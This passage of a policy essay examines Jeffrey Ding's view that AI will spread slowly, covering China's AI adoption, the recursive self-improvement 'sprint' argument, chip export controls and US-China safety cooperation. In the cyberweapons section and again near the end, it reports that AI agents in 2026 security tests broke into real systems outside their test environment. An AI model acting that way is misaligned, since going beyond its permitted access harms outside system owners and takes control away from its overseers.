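Many analysts accept that adoption matters most and conclude that China is winning. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, cite Ding's book in support of their argument and then say that China "may be years ahead" in deploying AI. They give these examples:

- **Factories:** China installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has passed Germany and Japan in robots per worker.
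- **Ports:** it has 18 fully automated terminals, with another 27 under construction.
- **Hospitals:** 260 of them, in nearly every province, use DeepSeek.
- **Public trust:** in a 2025 survey, 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32 percent in the United States.

They argue that China's 105 million manufacturing workers, compared with 13 million in America, give it far more practical knowledge of how to fit new machines into production. China also has abundant electricity and a government that can direct money towards a single goal.

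China's government has made AI adoption a national policy. According to an article in Asia Times, programmes such as AI Plus, which Beijing announced in 2024 and set out in detail in 2025, push models into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery and government services, and China's "diffusion-first posture" is already producing results. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen discusses a forthcoming paper with Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School whose title uses the term "diffusion-forward" for China's AI strategy.

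Some Chinese scholars hold the opposite view to Ding's. Huang Ping, whose views Farquharson summarizes in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, thinks China is at a disadvantage in making original breakthroughs but is strong at scaling them up and commercializing them. He wants the state to use its purchasing power to create markets for AI applications rather than spend heavily on basic research. Teddy Collins similarly said on ChinaTalk that Ding's finding would surprise people used to hearing that China can copy and scale but not invent.

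### What Ding can say in reply

Ding acknowledges that China has spread some technologies very quickly, including high-speed rail, mobile payments, e-commerce and food delivery, but he regards them as exceptions. The state can build a railway without persuading millions of businesses to reorganize, and a consumer can start using a payment app in minutes. He is interested in whether small manufacturers in inland provinces change how they work, and he thinks technologies such as cloud computing have been slow to reach them.

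In response to Garcia's example of electric vehicles, Ding says they are a remarkable success but serve only transport. He says China could end up like Japan, with some world-leading industries alongside many unproductive ones.

This also helps explain his disagreement with Huang. China is plainly very good at making and selling a product in enormous numbers, but that is a different skill from getting every other industry to change its methods.

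The reply is a good answer to some of Klaassen and McDonald's evidence. Ports and hospitals are large organizations, many of them under state control, and a hospital that has DeepSeek may not use it much. Klaassen and McDonald also credit AI with cutting power outages from ten hours to three seconds, which can hardly be true of China's grid as a whole.

Ding's testimonies and his 2024 article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute list industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese firms have been slow to adopt. The main Chinese reports behind that list date from 2019 and 2020. If China has since overtaken Germany and Japan in robots per worker, that part of his case is out of date, and the rest of the list needs checking too. He could not reply that his argument is about adoption by businesses, because factories are businesses. He could still say that the robots may be concentrated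 in big coastal factories, but he would need evidence.

### What would settle it

Recent figures on business use of AI should show which side is right, but Ding warns against relying on the most common kind, surveys that ask companies whether they use AI. He told UBS that when 90 percent of companies in an industry say they are "using AI", the number probably misleads more than it informs, because respondents interpret the question differently and exaggerate. To illustrate the problem, his essay on the implementation gap cites a 2024 Reuters Institute survey in which many people who had tried tools like ChatGPT had used them only once or twice. Only 7 percent of American and 1 percent of Japanese respondents used ChatGPT every day. He took this as a sign that slow adoption is not unique to China.

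The warning counts against Klaassen and McDonald, who report that only 40 percent of American and European firms have built AI into their work. They give no Chinese figure for the same question, so they are comparing Western surveys with Chinese robots and ports. Their figures on public trust show that people may be willing to accept AI, not that companies are using it. Ding would also have to be cautious about any Chinese survey that supported him.

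Ding would rather look at job advertisements for people with AI skills, and at how many tokens, the small units of text or other data that models process, each sector uses. He mentions that Microsoft's AI Economy Institute has compared token use across countries. National totals are more useful than yes-or-no surveys because they reflect how much people use AI. But a country could rank high because its citizens chat with AI all day while its factories don't use it, and Ding's argument depends on that difference. Figures for individual firms would be better, but he says they are hard to get. Researchers would also need a way to count the models that companies run privately on their own machines.

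Ding ultimately cares about productivity, and the older figures support his view. Measured against all inputs together, China's productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the global financial crisis and by 0.7 percent a year from 2009 to 2018. Another estimate is that it fell by 0.5 percent a year between 2010 and 2017. China built most of its high-speed rail and took up mobile payments in those years, so rapid adoption of a few conspicuous technologies was not enough to keep productivity growing quickly.

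Ding notes that productivity growth slowed in many other countries at the same time, and he blames wasteful infrastructure spending for much of China's decline. The figures also end before ChatGPT, DeepSeek or AI Plus existed, so they cannot show whether Chinese companies are adopting AI slowly now. They are still a good reason to doubt that fast trains and payment apps prove much about AI.

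## Whether AI will spread slowly, and what follows for policy

Ding's advice depends on AI spreading slowly, as electricity and the computer did. If a country could build an extremely powerful AI within a few years and immediately use it to disable its rivals, it would hardly matter how many businesses in Iowa or Qinghai had adopted the technology. Many people in American national security expect something like this. Ding's reply to them, *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), written for the think tank RAND, argues that the United States is training for the wrong race.

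### The sprint and the marathon

Ding proposes seeing the AI competition with China as a "diffusion marathon", in which countries spend decades spreading AI through their economies and there is no obvious finish line. He told the South China Morning Post that he calls the view he disagrees with an "innovation sprint". People who hold that view see a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. They think the first country to get there, probably within a few years, would win a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage.

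The case for the sprint rests on recursive self-improvement. AI companies already use AI in their own research, and a model that could do this research by itself could build a better model, which could then build a better one still. A lead in AI would speed up the leader's research, so an advantage of a few months could grow until nobody could catch up, whereas in most industries a small lead shrinks as competitors copy the leader. On EIG's podcast, Ding described the military version as an army of a hundred million AI programmers carrying out cyberattacks.

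These ideas became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT came out, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a prominent recent example, argues that there is "only a limited period of time" to set the conditions of the competition with China. Helen Toner, who wrote the 2023 essay on Chinese AI with Ding and Jenny Xiao, also takes automated research seriously. She discussed it as a major source of strategic surprise in The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?* (2026).

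### Would a small lead become decisive?

Ding told the Future of Life Institute that recursive self-improvement makes sense "in Google Docs and in speculation" but has little empirical evidence behind it. He expects rivals to make the same breakthroughs, as they did with the dynamo. Kynge notes in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) that Chinese models have been catching up with American ones. But someone who sees AI competition as a sprint could answer that rivals will keep pace only until AI takes over the research.

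Ding adds that even with a data centre full of artificial geniuses, adoption would still be slow. This is a good reply to predictions of sudden economic growth, but it is less convincing against predictions of a sudden military advantage, because a single intelligence agency could use a powerful cyberweapon without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

Asked about cyberweapons, Ding discusses Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. He says the most important systems are usually "air-gapped", or disconnected from outside networks, so attackers need someone on the ground to plug in an infected device. The Stuxnet attackers also had to build a replica of the centrifuge site. Ding cites Rebecca Slayton, who calculated that writing the software was a very small part of the cost once she included the intelligence work.

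AI would help defenders too. Ding draws on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argue that as both sides invest more, defenders can eventually find and fix most of the weaknesses an attacker might use. But this assumes the defender's AI is about as good as the attacker's, and people who believe in the sprint worry about a country whose AI is worse.

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI agents from several American companies broke into real systems outside the test environment. They didn't need anyone on the ground, which counts against Ding's argument where systems are connected to the internet. But breaking into a company's servers is much less than disabling another country's military, and his point about air-gapped systems still holds.

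If advanced AI develops as Ding envisions, a single winner is also less likely. His view comes from Eric Drexler, whose idea of "comprehensive AI services" was one of Ding's biggest influences at GovAI. Drexler expects superhuman AI to arrive as many separate services, each very good at a particular task, because that is what customers will pay for. Ding compares this to an app store. One country might have the best service for inspecting machine parts and another the best for driving cars.

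Gus Docker, the host, objected that companies were already selling general systems that could do many things. Ding answered that the best products, such as Perplexity's search engine, still tend to be specialized ones that other companies build on top of general models. Docker asked whether that would change if chatbots also began writing scientific papers and planning drug development, and Ding said "maybe".

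By late 2026, the evidence mostly supported Docker. The same few general models write software, prove theorems and look for security flaws. Specialized products are plentiful, but many depend on a general model, so whoever controls the best model has an advantage in many services at once. Ding's case for several winners now depends more on the ability of several companies and countries to build such models.

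### How long adoption takes

Ding says he is not a technical expert. He takes what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the outside view, predicting how something will turn out from what happened in similar cases. People at AI companies take the inside view, predicting from what they see in their own work. Ding thinks both views are legitimate, though he told EIG that everyone making these predictions is like a monkey throwing darts at a wall. He also thinks Washington hears too much of the inside view.

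On ChinaTalk, Ding described a way to measure how long a general-purpose technology takes to spread. The period begins when 1 percent of firms in an early-adopting sector use the technology and ends when the median industry reaches 50 percent adoption. Economic historians such as Nicholas Crafts have tried to measure this for electricity and information technology. Ding says the time has fallen slightly but is still several decades.

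For AI, Ding cited a 2018 US Census Bureau survey that found fewer than 3 percent of companies had tried machine learning. Klaassen and McDonald gave a figure of 40 percent for American and European firms in early 2026. Together, these figures would mean that AI had gone most of the way to 50 percent adoption in about eight years. They aren't really comparable, since the questions and the countries differ, and Ding distrusts such surveys. But the increase is so large that it still counts against a forecast of four or five decades.

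Productivity gains may take longer. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains did arrive, after companies had reorganized and people had learned new skills. Ding uses this episode, known as Solow's paradox, to explain why impressive AI might not show up in the figures for years. The delay also makes his theory hard to test early, because a technology that will transform the economy in twenty years can look the same at first as one that never will.

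Teddy Collins asked on ChinaTalk whether software is different, since another copy costs almost nothing and a few people at a few companies can supply everyone. Ding conceded that his prediction of several decades might be "a bit outdated in a software-based world". He also acknowledged to the Future of Life Institute that the speed at which people can share code is a huge difference from electricity, which needed power stations and transmission lines. But AI still needs hardware, and he noted that Chinese writers focus heavily on chips that could run a fairly large model on a phone or tablet.

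Ding credits Dan Andrews and his colleagues at the OECD with finding that technologies cross borders faster but spread more slowly within countries, but they mainly measured productivity, and found that the world's leading firms were pulling away from the rest. The finding about adoption times is closer to work by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that poorer countries now get new technologies sooner than they used to, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in how heavily they use them has grown. Both findings are consistent with slow diffusion, but neither is about AI.

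### What had happened by late 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. This is the first step in the argument for a sprint, and it happened faster than you would expect from a theory based on how electricity spread.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, his reply to Anthropic's paper, Ding discusses an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code themselves. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Their main job became designing the environment in which the AI agents worked and building feedback loops to monitor them. Ding argues that if three engineers at OpenAI had to change this much, a whole economy or military will take a long time to do the same.

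Ding is probably right that AI will spread slowly through the economy. But recursive self-improvement only requires a few laboratories to reorganize, and their staff have the skills and motivation to do it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the sprint. One of Ding's readers complained, fairly, that apart from one sentence the article was dismissive of the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

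Ding recommends looking at how much organizations pay for and use AI models, and by that standard, too, AI is spreading quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in November from the company's securities filing. Spending on AI doesn't prove that it makes anyone more productive.

The evidence on military use supports Ding more strongly. Anthropic wrote that a government could deploy new capabilities such as autonomous targeting "in weeks, not years". Ding replied that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also thinks people have exaggerated how far militaries have integrated AI into drones.

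Ding is scornful of Anthropic's deadlines. In January 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and the new paper is about 2028. Ding has been hearing since 2017 that AGI is two years away. That is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but a forecast that slips by a year or two could still be much more accurate than one of several decades.

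AI could spread quickly without the first country to develop it taking all the gains. Even if it spread through most industries in ten years, much faster than electricity did, the countries that adopted it best would still gain the most. The evidence from 2026 counts against Ding's timetable for AI's spread, but it doesn't show that a small lead in research has become impossible to catch.

### "Run faster" or restrict chips

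The timetable matters for policy because the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Ding calls this approach "Fortress America". He told EIG that no country can keep a general-purpose technology to itself, so the United States should "run faster" by adopting AI more widely at home. He also pointed out that even the most advanced economies get most of their productivity gains from ideas from abroad, which is a reason to stay open to trade and research. But he accepts some restrictions, and likes the Biden administration's phrase "small yard, high fence", which means strictly protecting a few technologies and leaving the rest of the economy alone.

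His main objection to the controls is that they may help China in the long run. They encourage it to develop its own advanced chips and to rearrange its supply chains so that future controls have less effect. Ding told Wang that the controls also remove Huawei's biggest competitor in China, Nvidia. Chinese developers would still rather use Nvidia's chips and accompanying software, but if they have to buy from Huawei, it can reinvest the revenue. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, these drawbacks matter more and a temporary American lead is less valuable.

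Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, defended the controls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He argued that computing power makes models better, and that five companies in the United States and allied countries make the vast majority of the equipment for producing advanced chips. Restricting access therefore holds China back, and more so each year as the best models need more chips. On this view, the strong model DeepSeek released in early 2025 didn't show that the controls had failed. McGuire added that Chinese companies themselves say they are short of computing power.

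His host, Sebastian Mallaby, had supported the controls in 2022 but was having doubts. Smugglers get around them, and Chinese companies can legally train models on American cloud services. Mallaby put America's lead at three to six months, and thought this might matter less than how quickly each country built AI into its economy and military. McGuire replied that a lead of 18 to 24 months would be too large for faster adoption to overcome.

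The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* has evidence for both sides. The Chinese company behind the Kimi K3 model stopped accepting new paying customers because it didn't have enough chips, which suggests that the controls work. But Meituan, another Chinese company, trained its LongCat model on domestic chips, which Ding said the controls would encourage.

The Kimi case also creates a problem for Ding. Companies need chips to run models as well as to train them, so a shortage can slow the spread of AI through China's economy. Someone who fully accepted his theory could support the controls for that reason. To oppose them, he has to show that they hurt the United States more than they help it, and his argument about China building its own chips supports this better than the idea of a marathon does.

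President Trump's policy on chip exports to China has satisfied neither side, and McGuire calls it incoherent. The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December, it agreed to let American companies sell more powerful chips there in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue, according to Your Undivided Attention.

Trump's officials also talk about "diffusion", but according to Transformer they mostly mean getting as much of the world as possible to use American chips, software and standards. Ding is talking about whether American businesses use AI well.

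### Foreign talent

Ding gives Trump's AI action plan some credit for acknowledging that slow adoption is holding AI back. But he told the South China Morning Post that the plan was like treating a sprained ankle while the patient was bleeding out. He told UBS that he was most worried about the combination of restrictions on international students and reduced support for higher education, including community colleges. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) similarly argues that Trump's trade and immigration policies are driving away talented people and foreign partners.

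Ding thought, speaking on ChinaTalk, that the movement of students and researchers between China and the United States arguably helped the United States more, because so many of them stay there. He accepted that those who take what they learn back to China help it adopt new technology. He and Matt Sheehan, now at the Carnegie Endowment, have studied one part of this movement by tracking former interns and fellows of Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Many went on to study or work in the United States, while many others stayed in China, where some started companies.

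Of Ding's recommendations, openness to foreign talent depends least on how fast AI spreads. A country needs the best researchers if AI spreads quickly and many competent engineers if it spreads slowly, and restricting immigration makes both harder to find.

### The danger of a weak China

Ding also thinks Washington worries too much about a strong China and too little about a weak one. He draws on Michael Beckley's work on "peaking powers", countries whose long economic booms are ending. The boom has made them powerful enough to challenge others, and the slowdown makes them more aggressive. Ding told EIG that if the chip controls worked perfectly, they might damage China's overall growth and make the country more dangerous.

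Starting a war can look attractive to a government that expects to lose a long economic competition. On ChinaTalk in 2023, Jordan Schneider gave the examples of Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany, whose leaders all convinced themselves that their countries were at a high point and that waiting would make things worse. Ding said then that he wasn't sure where he stood on this risk, but by December 2024 he thought it should be higher on the agenda than the risk of China winning in AI.

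This argument doesn't fit very well with the rest of his case, because if AI takes decades to affect economic growth, restricting AI chips is unlikely to cause a slump in China soon. The danger would be greater if AI spread quickly, or if the controls grew to cover much more than advanced chips. Cardiff Garcia objected that the United States can't avoid protecting itself against a country that sees it as an opponent. Ding agreed that some friction was inevitable and said the aim should be to confine it to a few areas.

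### Accidents and cooperation

The risk that has interested Ding most since he finished the book is that an accident could stop people from adopting AI. He told UBS that safety concerns had slowed the spread of nuclear power, and that more prudent regulation might have led some countries to use more of it in the long run. A single well-publicized AI failure could similarly set adoption back by years. Ding therefore doesn't think safety rules necessarily help the other side win. He would like historians to study, for example, how governments dealt with exploding steamboats and whether this helped steam power spread.

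The Trump administration's behaviour gives him some support. It showed little interest in safety in 2025, but held back a model's release after Anthropic developed its Mythos model in April 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly while companies were disclosing that their agents had broken into outside systems. It would probably take a much worse accident to put customers off.

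Ding has also studied accidents in military software. He told Wang that these happen partly because developers often don't involve users until a system is nearly finished. Even if the code works perfectly, a confusing menu or an oversensitive touchscreen can lead an operator to make a terrible mistake, such as shooting down a civilian airliner. Ding wants soldiers to test early versions, while there is still time to change the design.

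Ding thinks rival countries should help each other avoid accidents that could start a conflict between them. The United States and the Soviet Union shared some nuclear safety information during the Cold War because an accidental detonation anywhere would have threatened both of them. In his 2024 article "Keep Your Enemies Safer", Ding argues that this kind of help depends on scientists who already know and trust each other, because much of the practical knowledge they need to share is hard to write down. He wants American and Chinese AI researchers to build those relationships now, in case more dangerous systems arrive.

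Wang pointed out that an AI failure may be much harder to see than a nuclear explosion. In response, Ding gave the example of a military drone that malfunctions or gets hacked and enters contested waters against its commanders' wishes. Both governments would want a way to check what had happened and to tell each other. They could do this without revealing how their best models work. Cooperating to stop a powerful model from helping hackers would be harder, because the knowledge that makes one country's model safer might also help the other country build a better one.

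Anthropic argues that a large American lead would be safer because close competition discourages companies from being careful. Ding isn't convinced, and cites a model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors increases the danger in some conditions and reduces it in others. He also warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety, although he concedes that they might be worth it. By the time of Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading talks with China on AI. Ding's Cold War research suggests that such talks will achieve more if scientists from the two countries are already working together.
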